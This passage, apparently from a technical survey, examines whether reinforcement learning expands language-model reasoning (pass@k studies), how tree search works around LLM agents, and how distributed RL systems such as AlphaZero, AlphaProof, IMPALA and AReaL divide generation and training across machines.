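OpenAI's o3 also relied on parallel attempts. According to the appendix, its Codeforces rating of 2,724 rests on 1,162 samples per problem, which a learned scoring function ranked before o3 made up to ten submissions. In OpenAI's problem-by-problem results, 17 problems had at least one correct sample but fewer than 60. Ten random submissions per problem would have solved about two of these problems on average, while the ranked submissions solved 11. The rating therefore reflects better individual attempts, heavy sampling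 and learned ranking. The model reached it without the kind of selection method that people had designed for programming contests.

### New ability, or existing answers made likelier?

Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning can take a language model far beyond its starting point, as it did with AlphaGo Zero. This training can only reinforce answers the model has already produced, so it may just make the model give its best answers more often.

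Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With invented probabilities for two problems, training could have this effect:

```
                   problem A   problem B   pass@1   pass@256
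before training       0.30        0.02      0.16      0.997
after training        0.90        0.00      0.45      0.500
```

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. *Distillation*, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of solvable problems.

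One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may guess a numerical answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that the trained models then outperform the base models at every k. But lucky guesses can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues also saw it in programming, where passing all the tests by chance is nearly impossible. They also read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved in a school maths dataset, and found sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems.

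A second objection concerns how long the training lasts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem the model answers correctly in one of 8 attempts already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on it can't raise that figure, but it concentrates the model on fewer kinds of answer. When they increased training from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others became unsolvable.

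Some of those problems may appear newly solvable only by chance. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing. When they trained only on problems with no right answer among 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Such groups would have no effect under GRPO, so the benefit presumably comes from making the wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers.

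The opposite can happen to problems at the edge of a model's ability. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 8 attempts contains no right answer in 85% of cases. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can then settle on a wrong approach before the model finds a right one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the model a little guidance from a teacher on selected problems, until some attempts succeed and can be reinforced. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training, although part of the new ability comes from the teacher.

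*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case for new ability. If a task takes five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it succeeds 0.3⁵ of the time, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, it succeeds 0.7⁵ of the time, or about 17%. The researchers trained models on single operations in made-up algebraic systems, such as adding letters as if they were numbers, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the tasks that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became reliably solvable, with an average success rate of about 60%.

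The two sides agree on more than it seems, because they use different thresholds for what a model can do. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a task on each attempt fails 128 times in a row 73% of the time, so Wang and colleagues would usually count the task as impossible for it. With 1,024 attempts it would succeed at least once 92% of the time, and Yue and colleagues would say it already had the ability. With unlimited attempts, every ability would count as already present, since even random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof, and random moves a perfect game of Go. Yue and colleagues recognise this and limit k, the number of attempts, to what is practical. It is therefore more useful to ask how many attempts training saves, and on which problems.

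Two studies from October 2026 look at what changes in the answers themselves. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from (their base models), which could already reason at length. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from whether the model finished in time. On the problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their base models 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. With enough room to finish, the trained models were right more often. Problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points.

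Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model with 4 billion weights write the answers, but replaced its next token with the RL-trained model's first choice whenever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement in AIME scores that came from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. Using the base model's own first choice at the same points gave much worse results, so training had changed some important decisions and not just made the model more consistent. Each of these decisions affected everything written after it, and the answers became nearly twice as long.

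For models of this size, most of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers more likely. None of these studies covers a model with more than 32 billion weights, and the models that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 are presumably far larger and trained for much longer. For those proofs, the distinction matters little in practice unless someone can show that the base model would have found them in a feasible number of attempts.

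### Long reasoning and parallel attempts together

A developer can spend test-time compute on longer reasoning, on more attempts, or on both. Long reasoning lets the model build on what it has already tried, but the attempts come one after another, and an early misconception can affect all of them. Parallel attempts are independent and finish sooner, but the developer then needs a way to choose among them. The simplest way is a vote, which R1-Zero takes among 16 answers, but voting works only when answers are short enough to compare. o3's learned scoring function also works for programs.

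Developers have published little about how the leading models of late 2026 divide their compute between the two. OpenAI's mathematical results suggest the division depends on the problem, since the Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents while most of the October results took only one each.

A narrower range of answers also becomes a practical problem with parallel attempts, because samples from a model that always takes the same approach tend to fail together. Zhang and colleagues' mixture of two models kept more of the base model's variety. On the AIME problems, it did slightly worse than the trained model with a single attempt, 18.4% against 19.3%, but with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of them and the trained model solved 61.4%. The mixture has to run both models for every token, so it needs more compute for the same number of attempts.

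## Tree search around language-model agents

Parallel attempts share no work, so each one repeats the same early steps. Tree search lets attempts share a beginning and branch where the choice seems to matter. AlphaProof used it successfully with Lean checking every move, but DeepSeek tried it with ordinary written reasoning and failed. Researchers have nevertheless built many tree searches around language models since 2023, and more recently around agents that act on websites and software.

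### What a node is and where its value comes from

The designer first has to decide how much text makes up one move. A single token is usually too little, because the tree would be far too wide and too deep. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three common choices. A node can be all the reasoning so far, which each move extends by one or more sentences; a state together with one action, such as a tool call; or a complete solution, which each move rewrites in full. Small steps let the search abandon a mistake early, but it has to generate and judge more nodes.

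The program can't list every possible step, so it samples a few from the model, as Sampled MuZero does. Suppose an agent has to fix a failing test, and the program samples four possible next commands. Two open the same file, one runs the tests again and one searches the code for a function name. The program merges the duplicates, which leaves three branches.

The search then has to assign each branch a value. Some systems train a separate network to predict success from a partial solution. Others prompt the language model to judge its own work, which requires no extra training, but the judgments have the same blind spots as the work. For code, the search can run tests, though usually only once the code is complete enough to run.

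How the program backs up these values should depend on how reliable they are. If three attempts below a node score 0, 0 and 1, the node's best result is 1 and its average is 0.33. With a trustworthy pass-or-fail test, one success is enough, so the program should use the best result. If the 1 might be a judge's mistake, the average is safer. Wei and colleagues report that methods for code tend to use the best result and methods for mathematics the average. They also report that using 20–30% of the compute for evaluation works well across studies.

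### Tree of Thoughts, LATS and web agents

Tree of Thoughts, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, is simpler than Monte Carlo tree search. The language model proposes next steps and judges the results, and the program keeps the best few without counting visits. One of its tests was the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers using ordinary arithmetic. Two possible first steps for 4, 9, 10 and 13 are:

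```
step             numbers left     can they still make 24?
10 − 4 = 6       6   9   13       yes
4 + 9 = 13       10  13  13       no
```

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. If 6, 9 and 13 remain, for example, 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 such games with one written chain of reasoning, and 74% with a tree search that kept five positions at each step. When GPT-4 wrote 100 independent chains per game, at least one was right in 49% of games, and the chains used slightly more generated text than the tree. The game suits tree search unusually well because a solution has only three steps and each step leaves a short, exact state to judge.

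LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), also from 2023, applies Monte Carlo tree search to agents. Its moves can be tool calls, and its values combine the model's own judgement with feedback from the environment. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, which it reads in later attempts.

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), Jing Yu Koh and colleagues tested tree search on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites, using 910 tasks that require looking at images and 812 that don't. The search looked up to five actions ahead, with up to five candidate actions per page and up to 20 pages per search. A multimodal model scored each page from the task, the screenshots and the actions so far, and the program averaged 20 separate judgements per page. One search could require up to 400 judgements before the agent committed to an action.

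With a limit of five actions, search raised GPT-4o's success rate on the visual tasks from 18.9% to 26.4%. Without search, GPT-4o reached only 19.8% when it could take 30 actions. Comparing alternatives evidently helped more than letting a single attempt run longer, at least for a model of that generation.

### Trees that train the model

rStar-Math, from Microsoft in January 2025, is one of the closest counterparts to AlphaGo Zero among language models. Over four rounds, a small model searched for solutions to school and competition problems, and the developers trained the next version on what the search had found. With search, a model with 7 billion weights rose from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

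rStar-Math uses *search as teacher*, which DeepSeek could not get to work. Two features help it judge partial reasoning. Each step comes with Python code, and rStar-Math drops steps whose code doesn't run. Its value model also learns from pairs of better and worse steps, so it doesn't have to learn an exact score for each one. Running code is a weaker check than Lean's, since code can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing.

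*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses trees only during training. It starts from a 1.5-billion-weight model that had almost stopped improving after 3,000 steps of RL with verifiable rewards, and selects problems that the model solved less than a quarter of the time. For each problem, the program grows a tree of reasoning steps and checks the finished answers. If none is right, it trains on the wrong answer in which the model was most confident. This worked better than picking a wrong answer at random, probably because confident mistakes are more systematic.

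The tree also lets training give the steps of one answer different scores, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score. When a ten-step solution is correct, the last step gains 1, the fifth 0.5 and the first 0.1. Later steps get more credit because the result depends less on what came after them.

The table shows average scores on six mathematical benchmarks after further training.

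| Further training | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 61.70% |
| ordinary RL, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| ordinary RL, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95% |

With equal compute, DeepSearch gained 1.25 percentage points and ordinary training gained 0.08. DeepSearch's gain is small and took a good deal of tuning. Its first version scored 60.27%, worse than no further training, and it moved ahead only after changes to the value updates and the scoring of steps. Wu and colleagues compared these versions on the same six benchmarks, so some of the final advantage may come from choosing the version that happened to suit those benchmarks.

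The last change was to the selection rule. The program now compares all the unexpanded leaves of the tree at once, instead of walking down from the root on every pass. On very hard problems, this cut the average time per tree from 1,180 seconds to 1,071, which is still about 18 minutes per problem.

### Several models in one tree

Repeated samples from one language model often express the same idea, which leaves a tree search with few distinct branches to choose between. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) draws its branches from three different language models. It chooses which model to query next with a rule like the one for selecting moves, based on how well each model's past suggestions have scored.

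The small version uses three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. On simple programming problems, the four branches at a node were all different more than 80% of the time with three models, and less than 20% with one. Accuracy rose by over 30%. Raising the randomness of a single model's samples did little, so the variety seems to come from differences between the models.

SYMPHONY also asks the judging model how confident it is, and reduces the value when the model is uncertain. At 50% confidence, the value shrinks to 31% of its original size, and at 90% to 67%. The formula is symmetrical around 50%, so the value also shrinks to 67% at 10% confidence, which is hard to justify if the number means confidence that the value is correct.

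The most important component was a shared memory of failures. When an attempt fails, one model writes a short analysis, which is included in later prompts to all three. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the small version answered 59% correctly with this memory and 45% without it. Removing either the model selection rule or the confidence adjustment lowered the score to 51%. Learning from written feedback, which doesn't need a tree, therefore accounts for much of the result.

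Zhu and colleagues also report that SYMPHONY builds much smaller trees than LATS on HotpotQA. LATS scored 61% with an average of 67 nodes, while SYMPHONY with three large models scored 79% with nine. But another of their comparisons gives LATS 71%, so the two comparisons can't have used the same setup. SYMPHONY's large version also includes newer models than the GPT-4 behind the older methods, so its advantage can't all come from the way it searches.

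### Actions that can't be undone

In written mathematics, a search can return to an earlier node just by going back to a shorter text. A language-model agent's state also includes files, databases and web pages, and some of its actions are permanent. For example, it can't take back an email after seeing how the recipient reacts. A search can stay safe by trying only reversible actions until it has chosen a plan, but someone then has to identify which actions are permanent, and the consequences of those actions are often the most important ones to explore.

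Copying the environment solves the problem where it's possible. A software project can run in a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system that the search program can duplicate at each branch. Nobody can duplicate a live shop or a company's accounts this way. The search program could instead reload the start page and repeat the recorded actions, but if stock or prices have changed in the meantime, it ends up in a different state from the one it evaluated.

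A third approach is to plan in a simulation, as MuZero does with its learned model. RAP, another early system, uses the language model itself to predict the result of each action. The agent can then try actions without harm, but a long plan can fail at the first step where the prediction is wrong.

Slow steps are a problem for tree search even in a perfect copy of the environment. Suppose every command takes two minutes, a task needs 20 commands, and the search tries 50 commands before committing to each one. If each command depends on the results of the last, the search's 1,000 commands take about 33 hours. Fifty independent attempts also take 1,000 commands, but they can all run at the same time and finish in 40 minutes. Real tree searches can run some branches in parallel, but they then have less information when choosing those branches.

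When good candidates are rarer, a smaller share of those the judge accepts are good, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. If 20% of the candidates are good, about 69% of those it accepts will be good. On a harder task where only 2% are good, the figure falls to 16%. Tree search makes this problem worse because it returns to the branches the judge accepts and generates more candidates like them. Wei and colleagues describe cases where additional search lowers accuracy for this reason.

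### Trees against cheaper methods

According to the survey, tree search helps most in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked reliably, and adds little in open-ended writing. It is also a poor use of compute on easy problems, or when checking takes up so much of the compute budget that the search can't go deep. Typical gains in mathematics and programming are 10–40% over *greedy decoding*, a single attempt that always takes the most probable token. Since the searches typically use between 16 and 128 passes, this comparison is weak evidence on whether a tree is the best use of that compute.

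Zhu and colleagues collected results for several methods that used GPT-4. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and the programming problems are short Python exercises.

| Method | HotpotQA | WebShop | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | – | – | 80.0% |
| ReAct: one attempt with tools | 39% | 32% | 71.0% |
| Reflexion: retries using notes on failures | 51% | 35% | 77.1% |
| LATS: tree search | 71% | 38% | 81.1% |
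| MASTER: tree search with several agents | 76% | 50% | 91.0% |
| AgentCoder: a team without a tree | – | – | 91.8% |

The tree has a large advantage only on HotpotQA, where the environment immediately reports whether an answer is right. This feedback helps a method that makes many attempts far more than one that makes a single attempt, so a fairer comparison would be with independent attempts that get the same feedback. On the programming exercises, LATS does barely better than asking GPT-4 directly. AgentCoder does much better by splitting the work among an agent that writes the program, one that designs tests and one that runs them. Better tests may help more than better search here, though none of these comparisons holds compute equal.

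*When Is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024), by Ziru Chen and colleagues, tests this more directly. It compares tree search with ranking finished answers and with revising them, on mathematics and database queries. Tree search clearly beat ranking only when its judge was right at least 90% of the time. With language models of that period as judges, tree search was 10 to 20 times slower and hardly more accurate.

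Together with the Game of 24 results, this suggests that tree search helps when the judge can reliably reject bad partial solutions, since each rejection saves all the work below it. Otherwise, the same compute is probably better used on separate attempts, or on revision if the environment returns useful error messages. Today's models are much better judges than those of 2024, which should favour tree search, but they also correct more of their own mistakes within a single attempt, which reduces the need for it. Determining which effect is larger would require comparing tree search with these alternatives at equal compute, using a leading 2026 model.

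### ARC-AGI-3 and the agents in use

The program around a model can greatly affect its performance even without search. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed, which penalises trying everything. ARC Prize's *Results* list a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

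The adaptation concerned memory, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains it for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each turn the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's version keeps the reasoning and replaces an overlong record with a summary (*compaction*). On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

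According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same two changes raised that model's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% and lowered the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $19,000. On the standard setup, the score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted setup, it was at least 96.7% at every effort setting. On the standard setup, the model must have spent much of its extra reasoning recovering what it had already worked out.

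Other setups for these games do use search, but the model writes the search code itself. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a route-finding program for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Zeng, Wang and colleagues base their whole method on this approach in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against past moves, and uses it to plan. Even though the environment can't be copied, the model can try actions in its own simulation without making moves in the real game.

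With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 38.3% with memory alone. But Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80, using more reasoning the second time, and kept the better score, so second attempts account for some of the difference.

Companies disclose little about how their deployed agents search. OpenAI states that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex keep their reasoning and summarise long records in the way just described, and mentions no search tree. This is consistent with a single long sequence of steps, but doesn't rule out several such sequences running in parallel. The research efforts on Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes equations used teams of agents that exchanged results.

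Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry built on Codex. Independent agents each write and test a program for a puzzle from the older ARC-AGI-2, and another agent then inspects and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tries short series of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. With an open model on a single GPU, this method scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3.

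## Running search and learning across thousands of machines

That competition entry ran on a single GPU. Training a model by reinforcement learning takes far more hardware, because it needs very many attempts and each is slow to produce. Developers therefore spread the work over hundreds or thousands of machines, and most arrange them in much the same way.

### One game around the loop

The actors use a copy of the network to produce rollouts. Each actor works with an *environment*, such as the rules of a game or a proof checker, which carries out the actions and supplies the reward. Finished rollouts go into a *buffer*, and the learner draws batches from it to update the network. The new weights then go back to the actors.

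In AlphaTensor, each of 1,600 actors starts a game by drawing a matrix size and a basis at random. When the game ends, the actor sends the learner the positions, the visit shares from each search and the final score. Fawzi and colleagues get a second example from each finished game by swapping a random move with the last one, which leaves the solution valid. Games with very good scores also join the demonstrations that the network learns to imitate.

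The learner trains on batches of 2,048 examples, spread over 64 TPU cores. It made 600,000 updates in about a week, or roughly one per second. The actors load the new weights and use them in later searches. They don't need to communicate with each other, so it is easy to add more, and if one fails, the system loses only the game in progress.

### From machines that play to machines that train

The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used its largest set of machines for playing, not for learning. One master machine kept the search tree, while others ran the networks on GPUs and played out games with the crude policy. The whole system had 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Because the master kept selecting positions while it waited for results, it could have sent out the same line repeatedly. To prevent this, the program temporarily counted each unfinished search pass as several losses. If a move had averaged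 0.5 over 10 passes, counting one unfinished pass as three losses at −1 would lower the average to 0.15 until the real result arrived. The distributed version won 77% of its games against the single-machine AlphaGo, which had 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs.

AlphaZero played its matches on one machine with 4 TPUs, but Silver and colleagues used more than 5,000 TPUs to train it.

| System | Search or production of data | Updates to the network | Time or total |
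|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, match play in 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | none during play | – |
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 64 second-generation TPUs | 9 hours, 44 million games |
| AlphaTensor | 1,600 actors on fourth-generation TPUs | 64 third-generation TPU cores | about a week |
| AlphaProof, translating problems into Lean | no split given | no split given | about 100,000 TPU-days |
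| AlphaProof, main reinforcement learning | no split given | no split given | about 80,000 TPU-days |

The chips differ so much in speed that these counts are only a rough guide to the amount of computation. AlphaZero's shogi training took 12 hours and 24 million games. Its Go training took 34 hours and 21 million games in the 2017 paper, and much longer in the 2018 one.

AlphaZero used 78 chips to play games for every chip that trained the network. Search explains much of this imbalance, because choosing one move took 800 search passes, nearly all of which ran the network, while the learner could use the resulting position in a single training step. In chess, the system finished about 1,360 games per second.

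AlphaProof's main training was equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs for 20 days, or 80,000 TPU-days. Producing its exercises took even more computation, while learning to imitate the human proofs in Mathlib took only about 10 TPU-days. At an average of 500 TPU-days per problem, test-time RL on the 258 olympiad problems comes to 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training run.

### AlphaProof's matchmaker

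AlphaProof chooses from 80 million statements, many of them too easy, too hard or false. A central program called the matchmaker sends each actor a statement, a randomly chosen instruction to prove or disprove it, and a limit on the number of search passes.

Hubert and colleagues' matchmaker gives priority to statements that AlphaProof has never tried, has tried only a few times, or has solved in some recent attempts but not all. It lowers the priority of statements that AlphaProof keeps failing on or has proved many times in a row, and it stops assigning statements that AlphaProof has disproved.

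The search limit rises with the number of recent failures. If it starts at 500 passes, doubles with each failure on record and can't exceed 8,000, a statement with three recent failures gets 4,000 passes. The limit falls as successes replace the failures in the record. The extra search gives AlphaProof a chance to solve a problem just out of reach, and the cap prevents a hopeless one from taking too much computation. With GRPO, by contrast, it isn't clear whether a problem gives mixed results until the model has written the whole group of answers.

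The actor reports the result of every search to the matchmaker, but sends the learner only the proofs from successful searches. The learner draws 10% of its examples from Mathlib and 90% from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs. It made about a million updates during the main training.

A proof checker is a much less predictable environment than a board game. A tactic can run for a long time or produce an enormous number that fills memory. Hubert and colleagues therefore limited how long each tactic could run and how large numbers could get. They also compiled some common tactics to faster code, which made some of them six times as fast.

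### Cheaper samples in AlphaCode

AlphaCode's language model generates up to a million programs for a single problem, so its generation speed largely determines how much machine time the search needs. The model's *attention* operation compares a list of numbers for the current token, called a query, with a key for each earlier token, then combines the values attached to the best-matching keys. The model runs many of these comparisons in parallel, in separate *heads*. It stores the earlier keys and values in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them, but the chip has to read this cache from memory for every new token, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

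In AlphaCode, several query heads share keys and values. The version with 1 billion weights has 11 query heads and one set of keys and values, so its key-value cache is one-eleventh of the usual size. It wrote 4.74 programs per second on each TPU, compared with 0.37 for a similar model with standard attention. At those rates, a million programs take about 59 TPU-hours instead of 750. With 10,000 samples per problem, the two models solved almost the same share of problems, 17.3% and 17.0%. The largest AlphaCode model has 48 query heads and 16 sets of keys and values.

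### Learning from old weights

While an actor plays a game, the learner keeps updating the network, so by the time the game reaches the learner it is *stale*, meaning it comes from an older policy than the one in training. This is probably a minor problem for AlphaZero, because its network learns to predict the search's choices, and a search guided by slightly older weights usually still chooses better moves than the network would on its own. A policy gradient is more sensitive to staleness because the standard formula assumes that the current policy chose the actions.

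DeepMind's IMPALA (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) was an early large distributed system that trained agents on Atari games and tasks in three-dimensional mazes. In an earlier design, A3C, each worker calculated its own changes to the weights and sent them to a central server. IMPALA's actors instead send stretches of play through a queue to a learner, which processes them in large batches on a GPU. With 500 CPUs and one GPU, IMPALA handled 250,000 frames per second, while A3C on 200 CPUs handled at most 50,000.

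IMPALA corrects for stale data with a ratio, the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose action A always pays 1 and action B always pays 0, and the policies choose between them like this:

```
               old policy   new policy   ratio   ratio, at most 1
A (pays 1)        0.2          0.6        3.0          1.0
B (pays 0)        0.8          0.4        0.5          0.5
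```

The old policy's results average 0.2, but the new policy would earn 0.6. Multiplying each result by its ratio before averaging corrects this, giving 0.2 × 3 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0 = 0.6. Each A in the data counts three times because the new policy would choose it three times as often.

Large ratios make learning erratic. If the old policy chose an action 1% of the time and the new one would choose it 50% of the time, a single example counts as 50. Over a sequence of actions the ratios multiply, so ten actions with a ratio of 3 have a combined weight of 59,049. IMPALA therefore *clips* the ratios, which means cutting off any excess above a limit. With a limit of 1 in the example, the value function settles at

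```
(0.2 × 1.0 × 1) / (0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3
```

This is too low for the new policy and too high for the old one. With a limit of 2, the result would be 0.5. A lower limit makes learning steadier but moves the estimate towards the old policy. IMPALA's method, V-trace, also has a separate limit on the ratios that carry later results back to earlier states. That limit affects how fast the values converge, but not what they converge to.

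Two later systems changed where the network runs. In Google's SEED RL, the actors send their observations to a central machine and receive actions in return, so they don't need their own copy of the weights. DeepMind's Podracer puts acting and learning on the same groups of TPUs, and one of its two designs runs the environment there too.

### A batch that waits for its slowest attempt

Systems that train language models still separate actors from learners and use the buffer and the probability ratio. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites IMPALA and SEED RL among the work it builds on. But the policy is now so large that one copy may need many GPUs, and an attempt can last from seconds to hours.

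Generating text and updating weights also work best with different software and different ways of dividing the model among GPUs. One solution is to use the same GPUs for both tasks in turn. *HybridFlow* (2024) introduced verl, a widely used system that rearranges the model's weights between the two tasks without storing a redundant copy. Its throughput was 1.53 to 20.57 times that of earlier systems, depending on the system, the algorithm and the model size.

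If the tasks alternate, however, training can't begin until the last attempt in the batch has finished. Suppose each machine makes one attempt, the attempts average 10 minutes, and one takes 60. The machines are busy for an average of 10 minutes out of 60, or about 17% of the time. The *AReaL* conference slides give a more extreme example, where most attempts take 10 minutes and one takes two hours. In a large batch, that would keep the machines busy only a little over 8% of the time. A real GPU works on many attempts at once, so it keeps working after the first one finishes. But it uses its capacity poorly when only a few are left, because it reads the model's weights from memory to produce just a few tokens.

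IMPALA faced the same problem on a smaller scale, since a batch of games that advance together can move only as fast as the slowest one. It lets the actors continue without waiting, an approach that also works for language models. In AReaL, three-quarters of the GPUs generate answers continuously, and the rest update the model whenever enough finished answers have arrived. This requires a second copy of the weights. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) estimates that the second copy can roughly double the memory needed for the weights. Total memory less than doubles, because training also stores other data that the second copy doesn't need.

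New weights often arrive partway through an answer. AReaL then pauses generation, loads the weights, recomputes the KV cache with them, and continues from the same token. One answer can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the model. This method generated tokens 12% faster for a 1.5-billion-weight model, and 17% faster for a 7-billion-weight model, than waiting for all current answers to finish before loading new weights. Kimi k1.5 used a related method, *partial rollouts*, which stops a long answer at a fixed length and resumes it in the next round.

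Fu and colleagues compared training times with the same number of GPUs and the same number of updates.

| Model and task | verl | AReaL, alternating | AReaL, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, mathematics | 33.6 hours | 41.0 hours | 14.8 hours |
| 7 billion weights, mathematics | 52.1 hours | 57.7 hours | 25.4 hours |
| 14 billion weights, programming | 44.4 hours | 48.8 hours | 21.9 hours |
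| 32 billion weights, programming | 46.4 hours | 51.1 hours | 31.1 hours |

The asynchronous models were about as accurate as the others. The paper's headline speedup of 2.77 times comes from the first row and compares AReaL with its own alternating version, which was slower than verl. Against verl, the speedup was 2.3 times for the smallest model and 1.5 times for the largest. The advantage can also shrink when answers are short, because the training GPUs then can't keep up with incoming answers.

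Later reports describe similar gains for agents. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a 2.8-fold saving per sample from overlapping the two tasks across many sandboxes and reusing the KV cache more often, but doesn't give a separate figure for each change.

### How old the data can be

Letting generation run further ahead of training means GPUs spend less time waiting for long attempts to finish, but it also makes the data older, which can destabilise training. *ReFlow* (2026) calls this the staleness dilemma.

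AReaL limits how many versions old the data may be. If a batch contains 500 answers, the model is at version 10 and the limit is 4, the system can start at most 7,500 answers in total. When version 11 is ready, it can start another 500. The table shows how the limit affected the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024, the school mathematics competition.

| Maximum age, in versions | Standard PPO | PPO adapted for stale data |
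|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | – |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| no limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

Standard PPO did worse with a staleness limit of 4 than with no limit, so individual runs evidently vary a good deal. Still, the adapted version did better than standard PPO at every limit shown. There was little reason to allow very old data, because training throughput rose from 129,000 tokens per second with no staleness to 357,000 with a limit of 2, and only slowly after that.

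The adaptation changes which model PPO measures changes against. Standard PPO compares the current model with the one that wrote the answer, and stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a limit of, say, 20%. Suppose a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.10 when an old version wrote it, and other updates have since raised this to 0.30. The limit is 0.12, so training on the answer can no longer make the token more likely, even though it may still be too rare. The adapted version measures the 20% from the model just before the update, which raises the limit to 0.36. It separately multiplies the update by 0.30/0.10 = 3 to correct for the age of the data, as IMPALA does with its ratios.

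These ratios apply to single tokens. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each give about 21,000. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that clipping each answer's ratio separately leaves an error that doesn't disappear with more answers in the group. The paper's method, which limits the weights across a group, did better than other versions of GRPO in tests with delayed data.

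Discarding the oldest answers tends to remove answers to hard problems, because these are often long, and long answers are older when they finish. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) therefore separates the age an answer gains while the model is writing it from the age it gains while waiting in the buffer. Its method counts the waiting time in full, but counts less of the writing time if the model has changed little on that text.

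Even fresh answers can introduce error, because the engine that writes them and the one that trains the model can give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that this mismatch grows with staleness and makes a fixed clipping limit unreliable. Its method applies a tighter limit to the small share of tokens whose probabilities have moved unusually far.

### Ten thousand GPUs for one agent

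The AI company Reflection gives one of the most detailed accounts of such a system in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. Its reinforcement learning used up to 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training, and produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or about 40 per second. The four weeks include preparatory runs and a later stage that merged two specialised models.

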